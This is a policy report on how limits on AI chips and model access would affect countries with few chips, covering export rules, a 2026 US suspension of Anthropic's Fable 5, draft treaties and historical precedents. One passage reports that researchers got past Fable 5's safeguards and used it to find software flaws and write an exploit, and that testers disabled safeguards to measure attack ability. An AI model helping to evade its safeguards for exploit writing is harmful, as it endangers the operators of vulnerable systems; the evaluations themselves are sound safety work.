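The Gulf states would probably resist an early freeze on chip holdings. If it took effect in 2027, most of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would still be empty, and the site is worth little without chips. They would also want to know whether American companies' chips in Abu Dhabi counted towards the Emirates' limit or the American one.

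European governments that hope to host gigafactories would have a similar objection, since the sites would not yet exist when the limit took effect. Even serious talk of a limit could make the tender harder to complete, because private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money and would hesitate if a treaty might prevent a site from installing all its chips.

South Korea would have reasons both to support and to oppose a limit on AI chips. It makes much of the memory in these chips, so a limit would hurt its exports, and it wants to expand its own stock of chips. But a limit on the leaders would ease the problem Choi described, because the frontier would probably move more slowly while Korean developers tried to reach it.

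Japan might more easily accept a limit that applied only to clusters much larger than Noetra's. Japan's strategy relies more on industrial data than on having the most chips, and slower growth among the leaders could make that data more valuable. Brazil and Canada would probably give up even less, as long as the treaty allowed their public supercomputers.

A limit could also make a shared frontier model more affordable. Abecassis and colleagues expect the price of a leading cluster to rise about sevenfold in three years, mostly because developers keep building larger ones. If a treaty stopped that growth, a group of middle powers could save up for a cluster of the permitted size without needing an ever larger one to keep up. But the treaty could make a shared model impossible if it gave each country a small allowance and did not let countries combine their allowances.

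## Can these states rely on chips and models that others control?

For research and most everyday uses, renting foreign chips and models is usually cheaper than owning them, and a short interruption does limited harm. Relying on foreign suppliers is much riskier for essential services. In June 2026, an American government order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. Most users regained access after 19 days, and customers in allied countries had no more warning than anyone else.

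### Why renting is usually cheaper

An owner pays for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, while a renter pays only for the hours used. The hardware for xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 a chip, and India's IT minister put the world market rate for renting at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At $2.50 an hour, $35,000 would rent a chip for 14,000 hours, or about 19 months of constant use. If users needed the chip only a fifth of the time, roughly the rate reported for India's pool in March 2026, the owner would take eight years to break even, and by then the chip would be badly out of date. Electricity and staff costs would make the wait longer. The UN Advisory Body claims that a $70 million training run would have cost many times less on owned chips. At these prices, that could be true only if the company doing the training had kept the chips busy for years afterwards.

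Cheap electricity gives a country only a limited cost advantage in producing computing power. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper by Lokshin (2026), models trade in computing power among 85 countries. It estimates the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, after correcting for energy subsidies. It then adds the costs of selling it abroad, including delays over long distances and a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost when a buyer distrusts the seller's country. Production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries because hardware makes up about 90% of them, and its price is much the same everywhere.

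Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in more. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, although their costs are mid-range. Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle is whether investors and customers trust a country's data laws, regulation, power contracts and political alignment.

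The cost of finance matters too. If lenders and investors require a return ten percentage points higher from a local operator than from a large Western cloud company, the local operator's costs rise by about $0.29 per GPU-hour. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Some small countries do attract the money. Armenia, for example, is installing 50,000 GPUs in a $4 billion project. But a government that builds with expensive local finance will often pay more per GPU-hour than a foreign cloud company would charge.

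The same model also gives a reason for caution about renting. In the model, buyers in the OECD's mostly rich countries would rather pay more than depend on governments they don't trust, and this distrust wipes out nearly all the potential exports of the low-cost developing countries. This result comes from a model rather than from actual purchases, but the behavior is reasonable, and developing countries could have the same worry about American or Chinese suppliers.

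Public debt is another reason not to build. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published in November 2026 by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure their full cost poorly. The cost of India's plan to buy five years of computing time in advance, for example, is hard to measure because it depends on how many users turn up. The think tank recommends that governments focus on getting businesses to use AI productively, which depends more on better governance than on owning hardware.

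Evidence from AI projects in developing countries supports part of this argument. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a report for the think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg found from interviews, surveys and case studies that whether people adopt an AI tool depends more on how well it fits existing institutions and ways of working than on the model's test scores. A better model does little for a clinic that keeps its records on paper, for instance. Scarcity has also led developers to find cheaper methods, such as running small models on local devices.

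These findings are about what holds back adoption now, while foreign models are mostly available. They provide little evidence about what would happen if a supplier withdrew. If a country successfully follows the think tanks' advice, more of its hospitals, banks and ministries will use AI, so it will have more to lose if access ends.

### Free models still need chips

Models with downloadable weights are the obvious protection against losing access. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. Chinese companies dominate this field. Developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that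 they appeal to users partly because no country can suddenly ban their use.

CEPA is right about copies that users already have, but access to future models is less certain. In *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey paper, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that China could restrict the next generation of its companies' models, perhaps after someone used one in an attack on Chinese interests. A country relying on free Chinese models would then keep the ones it had but slowly fall behind.

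The free models are also weaker at some tasks that matter to governments. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. The testers also tried the models on 41 recent flaws in V8, software that runs code inside web browsers. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of them, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

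*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that data centres in most countries lack the GPUs needed to run such a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s, which would cost about $1.2 million at Colossus's price per chip. A national service would need many copies of the model, but most governments could afford the chips for one, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a comparable model. A government can also rent the chips from any of several suppliers and switch if one withdraws.

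### The American plan to cap chips by country

The supply of chips is harder to protect than access to models, because chips can't be downloaded. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the closest any government has come to capping AI chips country by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, would have sorted countries into three tiers and judged applications to export advanced chips by tier. The rules in the table come from *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

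| Tier | Examples | How BIS would judge an application |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Approve in most cases |
| Middle tier, covering most countries | India, Brazil, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates | Approve in most cases up to a national allocation, then refuse in most cases |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Sudan | Refuse in most cases |

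Each middle-tier country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of *total processing performance*. BIS calculates a chip's total by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000 units. The allocation therefore came to roughly 50,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Limiting total processing power prevents a country from getting round the cap by buying fewer but better chips.

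Every middle-tier country had the same cap, whatever its size. The cap allowed one H100 for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 56 in Jamaica. India therefore had an obvious reason to object, although most countries in the tier had no prospect of reaching the cap by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski record strong criticism from American allies in the middle tier.

The cap had large exceptions. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced new licence exceptions and changes to a scheme for "validated end users", companies that had met security conditions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards a country's allocation, so a university could have built a sizeable cluster without using any of it.

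The exception for validated companies mattered more. An American cloud company with this status could build data centres in a middle-tier country without using up the country's allocation, as long as it put no more than 7% of its AI computing power there. Based on Google's holdings at the end of 2025, its limit would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the country's own allocation. The framework would have allowed a country to host far more chips than it could buy if an American company owned them, which would have pushed middle-tier states towards renting.

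The framework differed from a treaty limit because one government wrote it and exempted itself. It also capped new imports rather than total holdings. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so nobody found out whether the caps would have worked or how the middle tier would have responded.

No successor had replaced the AI Diffusion Rule by August 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The legal powers behind the rule, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, remain in force. The Commerce Department can still decide on exports case by case, as it did for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain in November 2025. Each company's licence covered 35,000 GB300 chips. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so either licence would have exceeded a middle-tier country's whole three-year allocation under the rule.

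The Gulf states have therefore probably done better without the framework. A state with less money and less to offer Washington may do worse under case-by-case decisions than under a published cap, because it cannot know in advance how many chips it will be able to buy.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its powers against AI models. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of the chips that train it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in the online journal Lawfare. The events took three weeks:

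- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees.
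- **26 June:** The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models remained available. Most customers could therefore switch to an older Claude model, which limited the damage. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the suspended models into their work had to stop mid-task.

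The reason for the order remains in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the problem was more serious, and that the bypass exposed an ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models it tested, so others could check its results. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

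Whoever is right, the order came without published criteria, and foreign customers had no way to challenge it. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days.

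Leaders reacted at that week's G7 summit in France. President Emmanuel Macron said his country would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Macron was threatening to buy elsewhere, while Modi was asking for a more dependable supply from the same source. Modi's request is close to the G77's demand for non-discriminatory access.

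The suspension also strengthened the case for pooling. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to share compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, was less convinced that Europe should join the race. She favoured smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost. Her argument works well for most office tasks but less well for cyber defence, where the tests of Kimi K3 found a much larger gap.

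Access to the most capable models has not fully returned to normal. On 1 July, Fable 5 was available again, but Anthropic was still discussing with the US government which foreign partners could use Mythos 5. It had also promised American officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, and G7 members discussed a similar scheme for countries. Poor countries would probably be the last to get access under any such scheme, though they might benefit most from it because they have the weakest cyber defences.

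A single episode is limited evidence. The government reversed itself within three weeks, under pressure from industry and allies, and it has not cut off rented chips or ordinary cloud services in this way. But the order stretched the law in a way that could affect both. Until then, a foreigner's use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though GPS was free and nearly always worked. The comparison explains why assurances from Washington may not satisfy allies. But a satellite system, once built, does the same job as GPS, whereas few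 states could afford to keep up with leading AI models, whose cost multiplies by two to three and a half each year.

### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

Both leading AI powers are gathering partners. The American-led group Pax Silica began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. By August 2026, its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members affirm a commitment to shared prosperity and economic security and call a reliable supply chain indispensable.

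China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its secretariat in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement creating it on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 members, according to The Next Web. China presents it as a defence of "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to choose its own technological path. President Xi Jinping argued at the accompanying summit that no single country should monopolise AI.

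Neither bloc appears to have promised its members a quantity of chips or computing time. What they offer is less direct:

- **Pax Silica** offers every member what India gained by joining: a place in talks on the supply chain and perhaps a better chance of an export licence.
- **China** offers open models, which any country can already download, and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. The number of places comes from Chinese state media, without independent confirmation.

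China also has few chips to give away, because Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. So a developing country that wants compute in the next year or two would probably get more from American suppliers. It could still get good free models from Chinese companies without joining any organization or program.

The United States may try to stop countries from belonging to both groups. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that a draft State Department letter would warn dozens of countries that joining China's framework would exclude them from the American-led coalition. The draft includes the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but does not name China or WAICO. The State Department had not sent it when The Next Web covered it later that month.

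Chinese state media still took the threat seriously. In the state newspaper Global Times, Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (2026) quoted Chinese observers who said the policy would split AI supply chains.

An exclusive rule would hurt many G77 members and some middle powers. A government might now run a Chinese model on American chips. This is often the cheapest combination, and it gives the government some protection against a decision by either country. If Washington made chip sales depend on staying out of Chinese arrangements, governments would find it harder to hedge in this way. However, the reported draft concerns membership of a coalition, and the reports do not say that it would ban Chinese models or cut off chips.

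### When renting is enough

Renting is enough for work that can wait or move elsewhere. A university training a language model can save its progress and, if the cloud company withdraws, resume on another company's machines a few weeks later. A farm-advice service or a ministry's translation tool can switch to a free model with little loss of quality. These users need a second supplier, preferably under a different government, and their own copies of the data and weights. Buying a national cluster for them would usually waste money, at least until demand is high enough to keep it busy.

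Relying on chips and models that others control is not enough for hospitals, payment systems or electricity grids that would fail if an AI service stopped. A government can protect these by running an open model on chips it controls inside the country. Woodward and Rogoyski call this sovereignty at the level of inference and think it is within reach of many states that could never train a leading model. A few hundred chips might be enough for the most important services. A foreign-owned data centre offers less protection, even if it is inside the country.

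Cyber defence is harder because owning chips does not give a country access to the best models, which are much better than the free ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access in advance, sharing capacity within a region and training more specialists. They also stress ordinary precautions, such as installing software updates, because basic failings still account for most successful attacks. A poor country with unpatched computers would gain more from updating them than from guaranteed access to Mythos.

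States that want to develop their own advanced models cannot safely rely on rented chips. They need thousands of chips for months, and a supplier or its government could cut off access before the project is finished. Owning the chips removes that risk for several years, until they need replacing.

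## How would a limit on chip stockpiles fall on states that hold few chips?

A limit on chip stockpiles could keep states with few chips far behind or let them catch up completely, depending mostly on whether the treaty bases each state's limit on what it already holds. The most detailed draft treaty restricts what people may do with chips but sets no national limits on them. It also puts nearly all large clusters under American and Chinese supervision. India could go on buying chips under this draft, but the restrictions and supervision would still affect it.

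### The MIRI draft

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and they call their numbers best guesses.

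The main rules depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model. The last column shows how long that training would take on 16 H100s.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) | Free | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

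The ban would start at about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to further train models that already exist when the agreement takes effect.

To enforce these rules, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors can enter. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Each government would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then have to update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval.

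Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors on site, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, but could add others. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily work. A training run in the middle band would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either inspector could stop it.

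No article in the draft limits how many chips a state may hold. The technical body would by default favour chip sales between members and oppose sales to everyone else. The council could control quantity only by capping the world's yearly chip production, at a level that leaves enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. The draft has no rule for dividing a capped supply among countries, so the chips would presumably go to whoever paid most. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that manufacturing capacity is already the main constraint on companies planning to buy more AI chips. A cap below that capacity would make chips scarcer and hurt poor buyers most.

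### What the draft would mean for a latecomer

A latecomer would gain from joining. It would get favourable treatment when buying chips, which would be an improvement on the American system of case-by-case licences, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. But the United States or China could still veto a sale, so the draft does not guarantee the non-discriminatory access that the G77 wants.

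The training rules would hurt latecomers more than the chip rules would. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the 4,096 H100s that India reportedly allotted to the startup Sarvam AI would reach the banned level of training in about three days. The 5,000 GPU-hours that India's national pool approves automatically, if used on H100s, are enough for almost twice the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations. An Indian university could therefore need a Chinese official's written permission for a project that its own government approves without review. India would find this very hard to accept, as would any government that shares the G77's concern with policy space.

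Meanwhile, companies could keep running the models they have. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and most notable models come from the United States and China. The draft thus grandfathers models as well as chips. Latecomers could still download and adapt the open models. The limit on further training allows about 28,000 H100-hours at the same efficiency, which is plenty to teach a model a local language but too little for large improvements.

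Two other rules conflict with what developing countries have planned:

- **Location.** Governments must not spread their chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes impractical, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. The Kigali declaration's regional infrastructure and the UN Advisory Body's distributed network could probably both go ahead with a few large sites, but not with dozens of small ones.
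- **Chipmaking.** Selling chipmaking equipment to another member would require the consent of both the United States and China. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways of making them. A latecomer could buy chips but would have little chance of building its own industry to make them.

A limit would also create administrative burdens. A state accused of a violation would have five days to respond, which is very little time for a small ministry with few AI experts.

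### Quotas and production caps

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the number of chips directly. Chip-producing states would agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. Their examples of participants are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They compare the scheme to OPEC, whose members coordinate oil production, and to the American system of yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on expected legitimate use.

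Al Ramiah and colleagues would also limit how many chips each buyer could import. An international council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would classify buyers and decide what they could have. They say the quantities should reflect development as well as safety and geopolitics, but give no formula. A country that had never been able to afford many chips would get a small quota if the council estimated legitimate use from past demand, but could get a large one if it used population or unmet need.

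In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement without quotas. Countries that accept and comply with safeguards could buy large amounts of compute, while participating states would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to other countries. A latecomer's stockpile would then depend on its compliance and its budget rather than on how many chips it started with.

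*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests worldwide caps for different uses of chips. According to a critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the cap on chips serving consumers is 100,000 H100-equivalents with a guarantee that the provider keeps no record of their requests, 100 million with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion with none. The last cap is thousands of times the world's present stock, and the scenario does not divide the caps among countries. The group has also considered tradable permits for consumer chips if production roughly doubles, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

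*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that international proposals depend on technology that is not yet ready, such as chips that reliably measure their own use.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the stated aim of the Biden administration's withdrawn export rule was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) says the rule was meant to preserve American dominance in training leading models, and that it required American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. Countries with few chips therefore have good reason to ask what a national cap is for.

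The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that the "count-and-cap" approach of arms control does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over chips, factories and talent. This matters especially to poor countries because a limit on chips, unlike a limit on missiles, might mean giving up hospital services or farm advice.

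### An invented example

This example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its numbers are invented but loosely resemble those of the United States and India. An incumbent has 10 million chips and 340 million people, or one chip for every 34 people. A latecomer has 50,000 equally powerful chips and 1.4 billion people, or one chip for every 28,000 people.

| Rule | Incumbent's chips | Latecomer's chips | Ratio |
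|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current holdings | 10 million | 50,000 | 200 to 1 |
| 20% cut for both | 8 million | 40,000 | 200 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 1 million | 1 million | Up to 1 million | 1 to 1 if the latecomer reaches the ceiling |
| One chip per 1,000 people | 340,000 | Up to 1.4 million | About 1 to 4 if the latecomer uses its full allowance |
| Freeze for the incumbent only, latecomer grows 50% a year | 10 million | About 2.9 million after ten years | About 3.5 to 1 |

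An equal percentage cut still leaves the incumbent with 200 times as many chips as the latecomer, even though it sounds fair and takes far more chips from the incumbent (2 million, compared with 10,000). The latecomer also has to give up chips when it has hardly any.

A common ceiling of 1 million chips lets the latecomer grow twentyfold, but the incumbent must give up 90% of its chips. At the $35,000 a chip that xAI paid for Colossus, those 9 million chips cost $315 billion, so the incumbent would need a very strong reason to agree. The latecomer would at first gain only the right to grow, because reaching the ceiling would cost it another $33 billion.

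Allocating chips by population favours latecomers even more, but it would divide the states that now have few chips. At one chip per 1,000 people, South Korea, with about 52 million people, could hold 52,000 chips, a fifth of the number of Nvidia GPUs it plans to add. The United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million, could hold 11,000, less than a third of what the American licence for G42 alone allows. India would probably support this formula, and the Emirates would almost certainly oppose it.

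Freezing only the incumbent's stockpile is the gentlest way to narrow the gap, because nobody has to scrap any chips. It is also slow and expensive, since the latecomer would take just over 13 years to catch up and would have to buy nearly a million chips in the tenth year alone. These figures don't account for chips wearing out or algorithms improving, either of which could change them a great deal.

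MIRI's training limit would narrow the gap between these two states in developing new models, but not in using them. With 50,000 H100s in one cluster, the latecomer could complete the largest permitted training run in under six hours. The incumbent would not be allowed to train a bigger model with its other 9.95 million chips, but it could use them to run many more copies of existing models, and so offer far more AI services to its companies and citizens.

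### Would grandfathering lock latecomers out?

The fear among latecomers is that a limit would make today's inequality permanent. Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping" expresses it briefly. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A limit based on existing holdings would keep latecomers close to their baselines.
2. A state needs many chips of its own to develop advanced AI or get a fair share of the benefits.
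3. Without the limit, latecomers would narrow the gap.
4. Incumbents would control any later changes to the limit.

If all four are true, grandfathering would lock latecomers out for as long as the treaty lasted.

The claim about baselines follows from arithmetic for a freeze or an equal percentage cut, but it is false for a common ceiling or a population formula. The MIRI draft does not tie chip holdings to a baseline at all. Under a freeze or an equal cut, the real result could be worse than in the example, because states may rush to buy chips before the limit takes effect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) warns that governments expecting a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile compute beforehand. Incumbents would probably acquire more chips than other states, because they have more money and closer ties to suppliers.

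A state with few chips can rent them for most purposes, but a freeze on stockpiles would make renting harder. If world demand kept growing while the stock of chips did not, rents would rise and owners would probably serve their best customers first. A state with few chips would then need its own more than it does today, but the treaty would stop it from buying them.

The weakest premise is that the latecomer would catch up without a limit. The largest American companies' share of the world's AI compute has been growing recently. If, in the invented example, the incumbent doubled its stock every year while the latecomer's grew by 50%, the ratio would be about 3,550 to 1 after ten years. A freeze at 200 to 1 looks good for the latecomer by comparison.

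However, the latecomer would have 2.9 million chips without the freeze and only 50,000 with it. Whether the freeze is good for the latecomer depends on what its government wants. The ratio matters more if the government worries about the incumbent's military or economic power over it, while the number of chips matters more if it wants AI tutors and better crop forecasts. The G77 calls AI a development issue first, which suggests that most of its members would care more about the number.

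Some latecomers might also do better than the trend. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, ranked countries as places to build data centres and found that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a site one year sooner. India ranked fifth, and would rise to second if it could build a year faster. If a treaty counted chips by location, those in data centres that foreign companies built in India would count towards India's total, even if Indians did not own them. An early freeze would take away India's chance to raise its total this way.

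The existing proposals would largely leave latecomers with little control over changes to the terms. Under the MIRI draft, amendments need a consensus of the Executive Council. At a review conference every three years, latecomers could complain but not outvote the United States or China. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, and the council could make sure that it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments ban unsafe training methods when most nations agree, weighted by "bargaining clout". In response to the critique, one of the scenario's authors said that the plan would allow more countries to have frontier AI. But a latecomer would have little clout to oppose a weighted decision that went against it.

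Two other arguments for a limit do not depend on catching up. One is that everyone shares the danger. If Scher and colleagues are right that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, a limit on the leaders protects Nigerians as much as Americans, and Nigeria gives up much less for it. The other is that this danger would give latecomers a reason to accept limits on themselves, since another developer could catch up if only the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, some other developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

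If a government accepts their view of the risk, this is a strong argument for limiting dangerous training everywhere, but it does not justify any particular division of chips. Inspected chips in Lagos would leave the world just as safe from a banned training run as inspected chips in Virginia. A state could consistently accept the training limit and reject a freeze that left it with 1/200th of the incumbent's chips.

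The other argument is that few latecomers would reach a high ceiling. Even growing at 50% a year, the latecomer in the invented example would take until the eighth year to reach 1 million chips. India's national pool has less than a twentieth of that number, and African public programmes are smaller still. A ceiling of 1 million would have no practical effect on most G77 members for a long time.

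A ceiling on chip stockpiles would affect only the states with the most ambitious plans. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could power around 7 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the world's chips in January 2026. The EU's planned gigafactories could together exceed the ceiling too, since their chips would probably be much more powerful than H100s. A ceiling on combined holdings could also stop the shared frontier model that Abecassis and colleagues propose. This does not hold for MIRI's thresholds, which are so low that a single university could reach them.

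### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Incumbents have the opposite fear, that they will soon lose their lead if they stop while others continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this using two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, his term for learning from the leader's work.

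Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy. As the gap closes, less remains to copy, and the follower has to rely more on its own research. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

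(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In Gan's main example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and a leader with a six-month lead stays ahead for 12 months. The more a follower depends on copying, the longer the leader stays ahead relative to its original lead. If diffusion provided 94% of the progress, the leader would stay ahead for three times its original lead instead of twice.

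A state with few chips can do little frontier research, so it would probably depend heavily on copying others. If the model is roughly right, freezing only the incumbents' stockpiles would threaten the incumbents less than they might fear. It would also help latecomers less than one would expect from the falling ratio of incumbents' chips to theirs, because the last part of the gap would be hardest to close.

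Gan then considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, so both countries have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. If compute doubles every three months instead, the agreement lasts only about 11 months.

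Gan chose the inputs behind these figures for illustration, so the figures are not forecasts. The follower in his example is also much closer to the frontier than India or Brazil, let alone most of Africa. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact times. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Incumbents would therefore have a reason to resist large stockpiles in other countries even if everyone had agreed to stop training. As a latecomer's stock of chips grew, they would probably demand a cap on it or much closer inspection.

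## What terms did latecomers win in earlier treaties?

In earlier treaties, latecomers won money, extra time, access to technology and, in one case, exemption from any target. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave poorer countries a fund and a later deadline, and none of them has left. Japan left a treaty that fixed its rank below the leaders, India refused to join another such treaty, and the United States rejected the one that exempted latecomers from any target.

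| Treaty | Latecomers | What they got | Who left or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan | A smaller fleet than the leaders, but no new Western bases nearby | Japan left |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967 | Promises of peaceful technology and disarmament talks | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal |
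| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Developing countries that used little of the main chemicals | Ten more years and a fund | Nobody |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Developing countries | No binding targets | The United States never ratified it, and Canada left |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Countries that depend on others for vaccines | A share of vaccines, in return for sharing pathogens | Not yet open for signature |

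### A fixed share of the world's battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty is the nearest precedent for a stockpile limit, because it capped how much of an expensive technology each country could own. After the First World War, five powers were planning battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. They agreed to cap the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. They also limited the size of individual ships and guns. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had developed yet.

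Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their possessions in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This made it hard for either to fight a war near Japan. The United States also gave up more than two dozen ships, many of them still under construction.

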